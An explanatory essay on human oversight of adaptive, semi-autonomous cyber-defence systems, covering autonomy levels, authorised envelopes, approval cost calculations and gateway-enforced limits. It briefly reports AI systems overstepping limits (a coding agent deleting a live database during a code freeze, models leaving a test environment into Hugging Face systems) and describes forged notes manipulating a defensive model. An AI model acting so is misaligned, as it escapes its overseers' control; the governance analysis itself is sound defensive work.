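# Human oversight of adaptive, semi-autonomous cyber defences

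## What adaptive defences do and where a person can intervene

An adaptive defensive system is software that observes an attack on a computer network and changes its defensive actions in response. It may isolate an infected machine, freeze an account, reroute traffic or set up a decoy for the intruder. Organisations use such systems because attacks often move faster than staff can follow. They keep people in charge of the systems because a mistake by the software can take a hospital's records offline, just as an attack can. Human oversight here means that someone can approve, watch, stop or review what the software does, and has the information and authority to do so. When that person can intervene depends on how the software works.

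### The action cycle

An adaptive system works in a cycle of four steps. It observes by collecting logs, network traffic and reports from monitoring programs on each machine. It then judges what the observations probably mean, chooses a response, and acts. The action changes the network, and so changes what the system observes next.

When one account renames thousands of files on a file server within a few minutes, the cause may be ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment for the key. Many strains add their own ending to each file name. The same observation may equally come from a data migration that the IT department approved last week, with a script that renames a whole department's documents to fit a new filing scheme.

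Judging whether the activity is an attack or a migration means checking whether the contents have turned into the random-looking bytes that encryption produces, whether the change calendar lists a migration for tonight, and whether this account normally does this sort of work. None of these checks is conclusive, because migration tools sometimes compress or encrypt what they move, calendars go out of date, and an intruder may be using an administrator's account. Intruders who use other people's accounts are fairly common. ZeroUno's *Global Threat Report 2026*, an Italian summary of figures from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that 82% of detected intrusions involved no malware and describes groups that move between systems as authorised users would.

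The system could then just raise an alert or save a copy of the server's current state. It could also take a containment action, a step that restricts a suspected intruder, such as suspending the renaming process, freezing the account or isolating the whole server. If the cause is ransomware, more files are lost with every minute of delay. If the cause is the migration, the alert was a false alarm, and isolating the server leaves the documents half moved and locks out everyone who needs them.

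If an adaptive system freezes the account and the renaming continues under a second account, the system treats that as new evidence and may then isolate the server. It is designed to respond to feedback in this way, but this also makes it hard to supervise, because the network may have changed twice by the time an analyst has read the first alert.

An automated defence follows a rule that somebody wrote in advance, such as freezing any account that makes more than 500 renames a minute. An autonomous defence assesses the situation and selects one of several actions, so nobody can say beforehand exactly which it will be. A reviewer can check a fixed rule before it ever runs, but with an autonomous defence can check only the list of permitted actions and the record of past choices, and so knows less about what it will do.

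Whether a person has to approve the action is a separate matter, since a fixed rule can run unattended and a highly autonomous program can be made to wait for permission at every step. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grades systems from level 0 to level 3. Level 0 only recommends, level 1 is a copilot that assists an operator, level 2 carries out parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points, and level 3 works from end to end with little or no human intervention. The survey stresses that the levels describe authority, not capability, so the same underlying model can be used in a level 1 copilot and a level 3 agent. An organisation can therefore lower a system's level without changing the model, and buying a better model is not by itself a reason to raise the level.

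### How the main kinds adapt

**Fixed playbooks** are lists of conditions and responses that a security team writes in advance. They adapt only by branching, for example by isolating the server if the renaming continues after the account freeze. Anyone can read a playbook and predict what it will do, including an intruder, who can rename 499 files a minute to stay under the threshold. The migration trips the rule every time unless somebody writes an exception for it, which an intruder can also exploit.

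**Learned policies** come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step *t*, the program receives a description of the network's state, takes an action and gets a numerical reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that links states to actions, to maximise the expected value of Σ γ<sup>t</sup>*r<sub>t</sub>*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the file server, the designers might subtract a point for every encrypted file and several for every minute offline. Training takes place in simulated networks because trial and error would damage a live one. Engineers may well freeze the policy after training, but it still adapts in the sense that it chooses each action according to the network's current state.

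Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute judge in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that such agents do well at quick tactical decisions, such as selecting a containment action or adjusting a firewall rule under time pressure, but struggle with reasoning about context and with network layouts that were not in their training. The file server case requires both tactical decisions and reasoning about context. Choosing between freezing the account and isolating the server is tactical, but recognising a migration takes context. If the simulation never contained a migration, the policy was never rewarded for leaving one alone.

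**Language-model agents** use a large language model to operate tools and work towards a goal over many steps. Shahriar and colleagues divide their operation into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. These stages describe the four steps of the action cycle in more detail, with reflection feeding back into reasoning. Such an agent could read the alert about the server, search the change calendar, find the migration ticket, notice that the ticket covers a different department, and only then propose to freeze the account. A playbook could do this only if its author had foreseen the case. The drawback is that the agent reads text an attacker may have written, including file names and forged tickets. Shahriar and colleagues found that most published attacks on agents target the reasoning and action-selection stages,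 which a human supervisor would most like to rely on.

**Moving-target defences** change a network's addresses, ports or software settings, either on a timer or when something looks wrong, so an intruder's earlier map of the network becomes outdated. If ransomware is already running on the file server, changing the server's address won't protect the files, though it can make it harder for the intruder to return or to find the next machine. The change can also cut off the migration script, unless the system gives legitimate clients the new address.

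Decoys often accompany these defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to plant honeytokens, false items that no legitimate user would touch, which give early warning and use up an attacking agent's time. On the file server, a folder deliberately left out of the migration plan would work as a honeytoken, because ransomware would probably rename it with everything else while the approved script would not.

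### In, on and out of the loop

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve the system's chosen action before the system carries it out. When the system concludes that ransomware is likely, it prepares to isolate the server, asks the analyst on call for approval and waits for her answer. Suppose files are being renamed at 4,000 a minute and she takes ten minutes to decide. If the cause is ransomware, the organisation loses 40,000 files in that time. If it is the migration, she declines, and the organisation loses only ten minutes of her time.

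With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The system takes the server offline at once and messages the analyst, who checks the calendar and ten minutes later either leaves the server offline or reconnects it. This stops ransomware early, but if the activity was a migration, it is interrupted and somebody has to repair it.

With a **human out of the loop**, people set limits before the cycle starts and review the results after it ends. These limits form the authorised envelope, a written set of assets, times, data and actions within which the system can act without approval. In the example, the server goes offline at two in the morning and stays offline until the review at nine. If the cause was ransomware, the outcome is as good as with an analyst watching, but if it was the migration, a department starts the day without its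 documents. Moving the person from "on" to "out of" the loop therefore lets a mistake last longer without stopping an attack any sooner.

The NCSC used this last term differently in its August 2026 guidance, applying "human-out-of-the-loop" to deployments that run without human review, as the news site DIGIT reports. Under the definition above, a person still reviews what the system did, but afterwards. Anyone comparing two policies should check which meaning each one uses. In the same guidance, the NCSC told organisations to work out first how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

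If an action finishes in two seconds and nobody can undo it, such as wiping a disk, the analyst watching it is out of the loop, whatever her position in the design document. One system can also combine all three positions for different actions. It might copy the server's state unattended, freeze accounts while an analyst watches, and wait for approval before isolating anything.

### How little time there is

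How long a defender can wait before responding depends on how fast the attacker moves, and most public measurements of attacker speed come from companies that sell fast defences. The best known is breakout time, which CrowdStrike defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. The average for 2024 was 48 minutes, so the company's "65% increase in speed" means breakout time fell by about 40%.

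An analyst who is awake and has the right screen open has time to act within the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but not within 27 seconds. Breakout comes early in an intrusion, whereas mass renaming tends to come near the end, so these figures show how quickly a defender must act to keep an intruder from reaching the file server. Once the renaming has begun, the time left to act depends on the speed of encryption.

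CrowdStrike itself is now moving away from the measure, as Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*. In one of the company's cases, controls at an Argentine healthcare organisation blocked an attacking AI agent, and 29 seconds later the agent switched tactics and targeted the domain controller, the machine that manages a network's accounts. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five credential hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack or reuse. This case is arguably more useful for oversight than any average because it shows how quickly a defensive action can become outdated. By the time an analyst approves a block, the attacker may already have changed tactics. CrowdStrike could watch these agents because their operators had left their tools in open directories, so the sample leans towards careless attackers.

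In Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described full intrusions within minutes and 26 agentic adversaries tracked in 30 days. Faster attacks need not mean more attacks, though. Martin noted in late September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since a Five Eyes warning in June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

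Denial-of-service floods, which swamp a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it, leave even less time to respond. Cloudflare, a company that absorbs such floods for its customers, found that 89% of network-layer floods and 71% of floods of web requests in the third quarter of 2025 ended in under ten minutes. It called this too fast for any human to react. That is plainly right for a flood of a few seconds but slightly overstated for one of nine minutes, and the published figures do not separate the two. For the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare reported that floods below both ten minutes and one gigabit per second had risen by 208%, while those above one terabit per second had fallen by nearly 69% from the quarter before. A defence that waits for approval is useless against the briefest floods, so a person can only set the limits beforehand and read the log afterwards.

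### How far deployment has gone by late 2026

In a survey of 274 papers, Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents were more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval. The survey covers published research, not working installations, so it is at best indirect evidence of what companies run. One practical reason for the gap, according to Dotterrer and colleagues, is that one person with little infrastructure can deploy an attacking agent, whereas a defensive agent needs integration, validation and the cooperation of a whole organisation.

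The most ambitious official plan is Britain's Cyber Shield, a joint project of the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers announced it in April 2026, and the NCSC gave details in July. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them. The agents would work within parameters that system owners, government bodies or regulators set, without necessarily needing human intervention, so in the terms above a human would be on or out of the loop.

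The NCSC's rollout plan is more cautious than its vision. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents will first find vulnerabilities and threats, then move to automated repair, and only later detect and contain breaches. Containment, which would isolate the file server, comes late in a programme that GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, plans to have running within five years. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, conceded "significant delivery challenges". Outside specialists said these include old infrastructure, slow patching, and weak passwords that agents will not fix.

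*One does not simply defend agentically*, published by the NCSC on 21 September 2026, gives a franker account of the difficulty. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, opened it with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems political. Martin argues that defensive work often lacks the clear signal of success that an attacker's agent gets when an exploit works or malware calls home. A failed attack may have no effect, but a defensive action that goes wrong damages the live systems it was supposed to protect. Some board members, Chismon wrote, would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". Martin concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because success is so hard to measure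 and failure can do so much harm.

The file server example supports his point about the missing signal. When the system isolates the server, the renaming stops, and that result looks the same whether the system has stopped ransomware or wrecked a migration.

The argument is weaker for defensive work away from live systems. Shahriar and colleagues found that most security agents, including defensive ones, are concentrated in stages where feedback is immediate and verifiable. For example, a team can test a repaired program by running the old exploit against it. Chismon makes the same exception in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, saying that testing applications before they go live and handing flaws to developers keeps the risk to the business low.

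Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a different objection in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. He argued that attackers cannot simply let an agent run unchecked either, because an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its operator arrested. This is a fair point, although the risk of arrest constrains criminals less in friendly jurisdictions. His objection does not undermine Chismon's argument about defenders, and Krell himself wants human approval for changes with broad or uncertain impact.

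Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and judging each candidate for automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He thinks there is not yet a way to prove that an action is as low-risk as it looks. One of his research questions is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. For the file server, that would mean knowing who depends on it before anything cuts it off.

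## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

An organisation should decide separately for each action whether the system may take it without asking a person. The same system might rank alerts, block an internet address and freeze every account in the company, and a mistake would do a different amount of harm in each case. The organisation has to make these decisions with incomplete information. For example, it may never find out everyone who depends on its file server, but it still has to decide whether the system may isolate that server on its own.

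### Tests for a single action

Actions that people can quickly undo are the easiest to delegate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because a reversible mistake wastes time and money but is not permanent. He cites a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The data was restored from a snapshot the platform had kept.

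Undoing a command doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Reconnecting a file server takes seconds, but a migration interrupted by the disconnection stays half finished until somebody restarts it. The useful measure is how long it takes to get users back to where they were. A block that expires after 30 minutes does better on this measure than one that stays until somebody notices it.

The second test is how much the action affects. Freezing an employee's account affects one employee, but freezing the account that a backup program uses may stop backups across the company. The organisation therefore has to count both the accounts or machines named in the command and what depends on them.

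The length of the decision window matters only relative to the time a competent person needs to review the action. If serious damage would come sooner than that, nobody can approve the action in time, so the organisation must either authorise it beforehand or bar the system from taking it. If there is plenty of time, speed is no reason to automate. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack et al., 2023) similarly notes, in discussing research priorities, that some defensive work does not need autonomous agents because speed is not its limiting factor.

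It also helps if something other than the acting model can check its judgement, though a second model trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, ρ, which is the checker's miss rate on the first model's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted independently. If a checker misses 30% of the first model's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, ρ is 3, and the check is much weaker than the planted errors suggest. A ρ of 1 means the two fail independently. Ghanem devised the ratio for models that write and test software and reports no measurements of his own, but it applies equally well to a second model that reviews containment actions.

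He prefers checks that don't use a learned model, where they exist. For the file server, the check could be a short program that compares the account and the time with the approved migration ticket. The program won't misread the ticket, as a language model might, but a missing or forged ticket would still defeat it.

Ghanem also asks whether an attacker can shape the evidence, a test specific to security. If an intruder knows that the defence takes the file server offline at 500 renames a minute, he can shut the server down without ransomware by renaming 500 harmless files within a minute.

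### When higher autonomy is justified

Ghanem uses these tests to sort actions into five levels, from L0, where a person does the work, to L4, where the system acts and people are told afterwards or not at all. L4 requires fast automatic undo, low consequences, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers, conditions that ranking alerts meets. At L3 the system acts within authorised limits while a person watches. This suits actions that cannot wait for review, provided that someone can undo them or check them independently. L2 requires a person to approve each action and suits serious or hard-to-reverse steps when there is time to consider them. At L1 the system only advises, because nobody can check its judgement and either the stakes are high or its exposure to attackers is high.

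Isolating a production server gets L3 if the organisation has tested automatic restoration, and L2 if it hasn't. Two companies with identical software can therefore assign different levels to the same action, and a company at L2 that wants to give the system more autonomy has to test automatic restoration first.

Ghanem does not say which level applies when the rule's conditions conflict. Freezing every account during a fast attack is urgent and technically reversible, which points to L3, but it is also grave and hard to verify, which points to L1. He probably intends the lower level, because he defines L3 as covering actions with bounded consequences. An organisation that adopts the rule should write down that the lower level applies in such cases.

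Ghanem argues that organisations should adopt higher autonomy, rather than treat human approval as the safe default, when an action is reversible, when they have measured how well an independent check works, when there is too little time for competent review, when the volume of requests would turn approval into rubber-stamping, and when delay helps the attacker. To show what autonomy can achieve, he cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. However, the contest did not involve a company's live servers, so its results provide little evidence about automatic isolation.

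The condition about volume has weaker support. Ghanem hypothesises that at high volume, auditing a sample of actions afterwards catches more errors than asking someone to approve every action. The hypothesis would be wrong if approvers kept catching the same share of errors when their workload grew.

Some decisions stay with people at every level, including whether to change the envelope, retrain or replace a model, disable a control, or accept the remaining risk. Otherwise, a system could make any action permissible by first changing its own limits.

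### The envelope as a set of combinations

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, offer a way to write the envelope down. They borrow the "operational design domain" of self-driving cars, which is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Their version for network defence is

ODD<sub>sec</sub> ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

where *A* stands for classes of assets, *T* for periods of time, *D* for levels of data sensitivity and *P* for defensive actions. The product on the right contains every possible combination of the four, and the envelope is the part of it that the organisation permits.

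Permitting specific combinations is more precise than keeping four separate lists. If the lists permit laptops and file servers, ordinary hours and migration windows, and isolation, then the system may isolate a file server during a migration. A set of permitted combinations can exclude that case while still letting the system isolate a laptop at any hour.

In Kang and colleagues' worked example, the system may observe, alert, throttle and isolate single machines on non-production equipment, during supervised normal operation, and with data of low sensitivity. It may not act automatically on customer-facing services, or during maintenance or migrations. It also may not revoke the credentials of a whole tenant, meaning one customer's entire share of a cloud service.

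The framework lets current circumstances change these permissions. For example, a severe ransomware warning, together with fresh proof that the relevant software is intact, might temporarily allow the system to isolate a production machine. Kang and colleagues define such conditions as applying to combinations already inside the envelope, but their example adds one from outside, so the rule is somewhat ambiguous. Anyone who uses the framework should list these exceptions in advance, or they could be used to bypass the envelope.

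At any moment the system is in one of four control states:

- **Advisory (s<sub>0</sub>):** the system proposes and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated (s<sub>1</sub>):** the system acts alone, provided that rollback fits within a set time.
- **High-impact automated (s<sub>2</sub>):** the system takes serious actions that people authorised beforehand and must review afterwards.
- **Halt (s<sub>3</sub>):** the system stops and keeps only minimal authority.

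Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can all move it from one state to another.

Three tiers set out what an organisation must do when it gives a system this authority. Tier T1 covers advisory systems and requires little beyond ordinary AI governance. T2 covers reversible automation and requires a risk assessment, logging, a means of override and a tested rollback. T3 covers high-impact automation and adds formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reports to a registry. Kang and colleagues also want two people to approve T3 actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or several tenants, so those actions would not be fully automated.

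### Two audits on paper

Kang and colleagues' first scenario is close to the file server example. A T2 system detects mass file renaming on a critical application server. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes a service principal, which is an account for a program rather than a person. The activity turns out to be an approved migration, and the system's response takes down a customer-facing service.

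Their audit finds that logging, human override and rollback all worked, but the action still fails because the envelope contained no information about the migration. They assign most of the responsibility to the organisation that deployed the system, because it did not connect the system to the change calendar. They recommend that the system drop to advisory mode whenever that information is missing, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before containment.

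Kang and colleagues audit this scenario as T2, which is questionable because their own example of a high-impact action is freezing a service principal on a critical system, and such actions belong in s<sub>2</sub> and T3. Under T3, the auditor would also have had to check for approval by two people, which the scenario does not mention. Users of the framework will probably also place one action in two states if its designers can do so.

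In the second scenario, maintenance causes the clocks on a network to drift apart. Many login codes depend on accurate clocks, so a burst of legitimate logins fails. A T3 system misclassifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes every credential in the tenant. This time human oversight fails as well, because the system refers the case to a person only after the lockout. Kang and colleagues would disable the system's ability to revoke credentials tenant-wide by default, require approval from both the security supervisor and the owner of the identity system, and cap how many accounts one action can affect.

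The framework summarises each audit as a score, which rises if the action was outside the envelope, if a qualified person probably could not have overridden it in time, or if the organisation had failed its duties of care. The score indicates how much responsibility the deploying organisation bears, not how much money it owes.

In both scenarios, Kang and colleagues applied their rules to assumed events and did not measure a deployed system, so the working rollback in the first scenario is an assumption. The exercises show that an auditor can use the framework to analyse a failure afterwards. Data from real operations would be needed to tell whether it would prevent one.

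### What waiting for approval costs

None of these frameworks puts a price on delay. A simple expected-loss calculation can, and it needs seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the alert is true.
- *C* is the cost of acting wrongly.
- *W* is the damage an attacker does while the system waits.
- *D* is the further damage if the reviewer refuses an action that was right.
- *r* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
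- *m* is the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses.
- *w* is the cost of the review itself.

If the system acts at once, the organisation loses *C* whenever the alert is false, so the expected loss is (1−*p*)·*C*. If the system waits, the expected loss is *p*·(*W* + *m*·*D*) + (1−*p*)·(1−*r*)·*C* + *w*. The middle term is there because some wrong actions get past the reviewer. Subtracting it from both sides shows that acting at once costs less when

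(1−*p*)·*r*·*C* < *p*·(*W* + *m*·*D*) + *w*

The left side is the harm that review would prevent, and the right side is the burden review adds through delay, wrong refusals and staff time.

Suppose *p* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9, *m* = 0.05 and *w* = $30. These and later figures are invented for illustration. For isolating one laptop, let *C* be $500, *W* $20,000 and *D* $200,000. Review would prevent $90 of harm but cost $24,030, so the system should act first. If the other figures stay the same, acting first is cheaper even when only about one alert in 70 is true.

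Suppose the system proposes to freeze every account because someone seems to be trying stolen passwords in bulk. Let *C* be $5 million, *W* $200,000 and *D* $2 million. Review would prevent $900,000 of harm and cost $240,030, so the system should wait for review. Acting first would be cheaper only if the probability of an attack were above about 94%.

This result depends on how many wrong requests the reviewer stops. If she approves so many requests that she stops only a fifth of the wrong ones, *r* falls to 0.2, and review prevents only $200,000 of harm, less than it costs. Waiting for review is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 0.24.

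Freezing accounts at once has an expected loss of $1,000,000, compared with $1,040,030 for waiting for the careless reviewer. Neither option is acceptable if a better one is available, so the organisation should improve the review or look for another action rather than let the system freeze accounts on its own.

*W* and *D* should include only damage that the action would prevent, and *p* should be estimated from how often past alerts of the same kind were true, because a model's confidence score may be wrong. The calculation gives an average, so it doesn't show the worst case, which matters to a company that could not survive a $5 million loss. An attacker who wants the accounts frozen can also set off the alert on purpose, so *p* may fall once attackers learn how the system responds.

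### A smaller first step

In the frozen-accounts example, the system could slow down all login attempts and block the most suspicious sources, then ask a person about the full freeze. Suppose these temporary measures cost $20,000 in disruption whether or not the attack is real, and prevent 80% of the damage an attack would do during the wait. The expected losses are then as follows.

| Option | Reviewer stops 90% of wrong actions | Reviewer stops 20% of wrong actions |
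|---|---|---|
| Freeze every account at once | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wait for approval | $340,030 | $1,040,030 |
| Slow logins, then wait for approval | $232,030 | $932,030 |

Taking the smaller step during the wait is better than both alternatives, even with the careless reviewer, because it reduces the cost of delay without risking the full cost of a mistake. It is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the damage it prevents, here $128,000. It is unnecessary for the laptop, because isolating the machine at once has an expected loss of only $100.

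On the file server, the system could limit the suspicious account to 50 renames a minute. Ransomware would then affect 500 files during a ten-minute review instead of 40,000, and a legitimate migration would only be delayed.

A mild response can still go wrong in the situation that calls for it. In response to the lockout caused by drifting clocks, Kang and colleagues suggest milder responses, including rate limits, blocks on particular sources and step-up authentication, which asks users for extra proof of identity. If that proof is another time-based code, the drifting clocks will make it fail too, and users will be locked out again. The organisation should therefore test each mild response under the fault most likely to cause a false alarm.

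### How other frameworks set the limits

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of automation for the teams that monitor an organisation's alerts. At level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At level 1, the software ranks alerts and recommends responses. At level 2, it prepares a response but needs approval before it isolates a critical server. At level 3, it isolates compromised machines by itself while analysts supervise. At level 4, it handles whole incidents and analysts audit it occasionally.

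Level numbers mean different things in different frameworks. Level 3 here involves a supervising analyst, but level 3 on Shahriar and colleagues' scale has almost no human involvement. Mohsin and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" in their level 3 heading but describe a human on the loop. A buyer should ignore the number and ask which actions wait for approval.

Mohsin and colleagues also calculate the right degree of autonomy, *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

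*A* = 1 − (λ<sub>1</sub>*C* + λ<sub>2</sub>*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk, *T* the analysts' trust in the system, and λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are weights. Trust depends on how well the system explains itself, how it has performed and how uncertain it is. If trust reaches 1, the second term vanishes and the system gets full autonomy, however risky the task. Less extreme values also give odd results. When both weights are one half and complexity and risk are at their maximum, *A* equals *T*, so a trust of 0.9 puts the most dangerous task at level 4.

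This is a serious weakness because a good record on small actions doesn't reduce the harm from a large mistake. In the expected-loss calculation, if an error would do enough harm, human review is the better choice at any confidence short of certainty, as long as the reviewer catches some mistakes. The formula also has no separate term for reversibility. Mohsin and colleagues' examples are more useful, giving high autonomy to blocking a known malicious address and low autonomy to investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

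Lohn and colleagues recommended in 2023 that policymakers set thresholds for authorising autonomous defences. An agent would have to reach a certain level of capability and trustworthiness before it could make decisions of a given risk, and riskier decisions would need stronger evidence. The thresholds could change with the threat. They proposed no figures, and at the time they had found no autonomous cyber defence in operational use.

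The main official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. It mainly concerns agents based on language models, so organisations that use fixed playbooks or learned policies have to adapt it.

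The agencies tell organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Operators or designers, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval and classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, need a person's approval beforehand. The agencies also want someone to review every request to delete logs, since a compromised agent could otherwise erase the evidence against it.

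For moderately important decisions, the agencies suggest that several agents approve an action together. Ghanem's ratio is a reason for caution, because three agents built on the same model may all approve the same mistake.

The agencies also recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. That is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but if a defensive system stops during a ransomware attack, the attack continues. For such a system, taking a small, reversible step and then referring the matter is often a safer default than doing nothing.

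On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to cyber defence, after OpenAI's models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Directorate expects agents to help defenders greatly, but wants organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. For the file server, this could mean letting the system save copies at first, then throttle accounts, and isolate the server only after months of good results and after restoration has been tested.

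### Whether anyone can list the envelope in advance

An adaptive system is valuable because it responds to attacks that nobody foresaw, so it may seem pointless to list its permitted actions in advance. Morley (2026) makes a version of this objection in *Earned Autonomy*, a paper from the security vendor NullRabbit Labs. He accepts that pre-approving classes of response works for known threats, but argues that the difficulty lies with threats that match no predefined category.

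An organisation can permit the system to isolate laptops without knowing what will infect them. The envelope lists what the system may do to the organisation's own assets, and a new kind of attack does not give the system new commands. It can still only isolate, freeze, block or throttle what its credentials let it reach.

The argument holds only if the list of actions is finite. A language-model agent with access to a general command line can do almost anything an administrator can, which is too many actions to list. The agent needs a few narrow tools instead, such as one that can only isolate a named laptop.

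The objection is stronger for sequences of actions. The envelope may allow the system to isolate any single machine, but isolating 200 in five minutes would shut down the company. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents can chain actions in unexpected ways and turn small errors into large ones. The envelope should therefore also limit the total number of isolations, perhaps to five machines an hour, after which the system must ask a human for approval.

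An envelope can also fail because of circumstances that nobody recorded. In the migration scenario, it contained no information about the migration. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up can keep using an approval that no longer applies. Checking the envelope again before each action solves part of this problem, but the organisation also needs a rule for missing information. The cautious choice is to drop to advisory mode. An intruder can exploit that rule by striking during a migration or tampering with the change calendar, so the system should still be allowed to take a small reversible step in that mode.

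An attack may be both new and too fast for anyone to widen the envelope in time. Under Ghanem's rule, an action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system may not take it. The organisation then suffers damage that a freer system might have prevented. It has to weigh that damage against the harm a system could do if it could take any action without approval, including in response to a false alert.

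## Limiting the system to defensive action

An authorised envelope could in principle include an attack on somebody else's computer. Most organisations have no right to carry out such an attack, so they need a defensive-only constraint, a legal or technical limit that keeps the system's actions inside networks its owner is entitled to change.

### How far a response can reach

Suppose the ransomware on the file server copies documents to a rented server abroad before encrypting them. The organisation could respond in several ways, listed here in order of how far they reach beyond its own equipment.

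| Response | Example | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Change one's own network | Isolate the file server, or block the foreign address at the firewall | The organisation's own equipment |
| Set up a decoy | Lead the intruder to a fake file server | The organisation's own equipment |
| Trace the intruder | Look up who runs the foreign server, or plant a document that reports its location when opened | Public records, or the intruder's machine |
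| Disable the attacker's server | Flood it with traffic, or ask the hosting company to shut it down | A machine that somebody else owns |
| Break into the attacker's machine | Log in and delete the stolen documents | A machine that somebody else owns |

In a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and colleagues describe agents that may act anywhere inside the defended network and use decoys, but take no action beyond it. This limit depends on where an action takes effect, not on how destructive it is. Deleting malware from one's own server therefore counts as defensive, but logging in to the attacker's server does not, even if only to read a list of file names.

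The right to act on a machine matters more than where the machine is. A company that rents a cloud server may isolate its own virtual machine, but not the physical computer it shares with other customers. A security contractor may isolate a client's laptop if the client has agreed.

Tracing is disputed because it covers very different actions. Looking up who registered an address affects nobody, but a beacon, which is a document that reports its location, runs on a machine the defender doesn't own. Supporters compare beacons to the dye that banks pack with banknotes to mark a thief. Critics reply that hacking laws prohibit running code on someone's computer without permission, and that the person who opens the document may be a journalist or another victim.

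Disabling a server is disputed for a similar reason. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so flooding the foreign server with traffic might take a dentist's website offline. A hosting company that shuts the server down, however, is only changing its own equipment. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that cloud and telecommunications companies routinely help the US Justice Department disrupt botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The Threat Disruption Center, which the US government announced in November 2026, relies on the same kind of cooperation. Its methods include shutting down malicious web domains, banning fraudsters' accounts and pausing victims' payments, according to *Trump administration announces threat disruption center to combat cybercrime* (Athrappully, 2026).

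An adaptive system can draft a report to the hosting company. A person should check the report before sending it, since a false alarm could take an innocent business offline.

### Enforcing the limit outside the model

Telling a language model to act only inside the company's network does not enforce that limit. An intruder could plant a fake note from the IT department saying that an outside server belongs to the company and needs to be shut down. If the note misleads the model, the instruction in its prompt may not stop it from shutting down the server. Software and network settings that the model cannot change must therefore enforce the limit.

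*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) makes the same argument for electricity grids, where a defence may have to act within milliseconds, so people have to exercise their authority beforehand, through its design. In the paper's scenario, the system may isolate network segments, reroute control traffic and block suspicious sources. But it needs human authorisation to operate physical switches or alter the logic of protection relays, the devices that cut power when they detect a fault.

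A gateway, a small conventional program between the model and the network, can enforce such a limit. To isolate the file server, the model sends the gateway a request with an action, a target and a duration. The gateway checks the action against the list of permitted actions and the target against an inventory of the organisation's machines. The foreign server is not in the inventory, so the gateway rejects any request that targets it, whatever justification accompanies it.

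The gateway also holds the credentials, so an intruder cannot get a password by manipulating the model. These credentials should grant narrow permissions. For example, the account that isolates machines should not be able to create other accounts, delete logs or edit the list of permitted actions.

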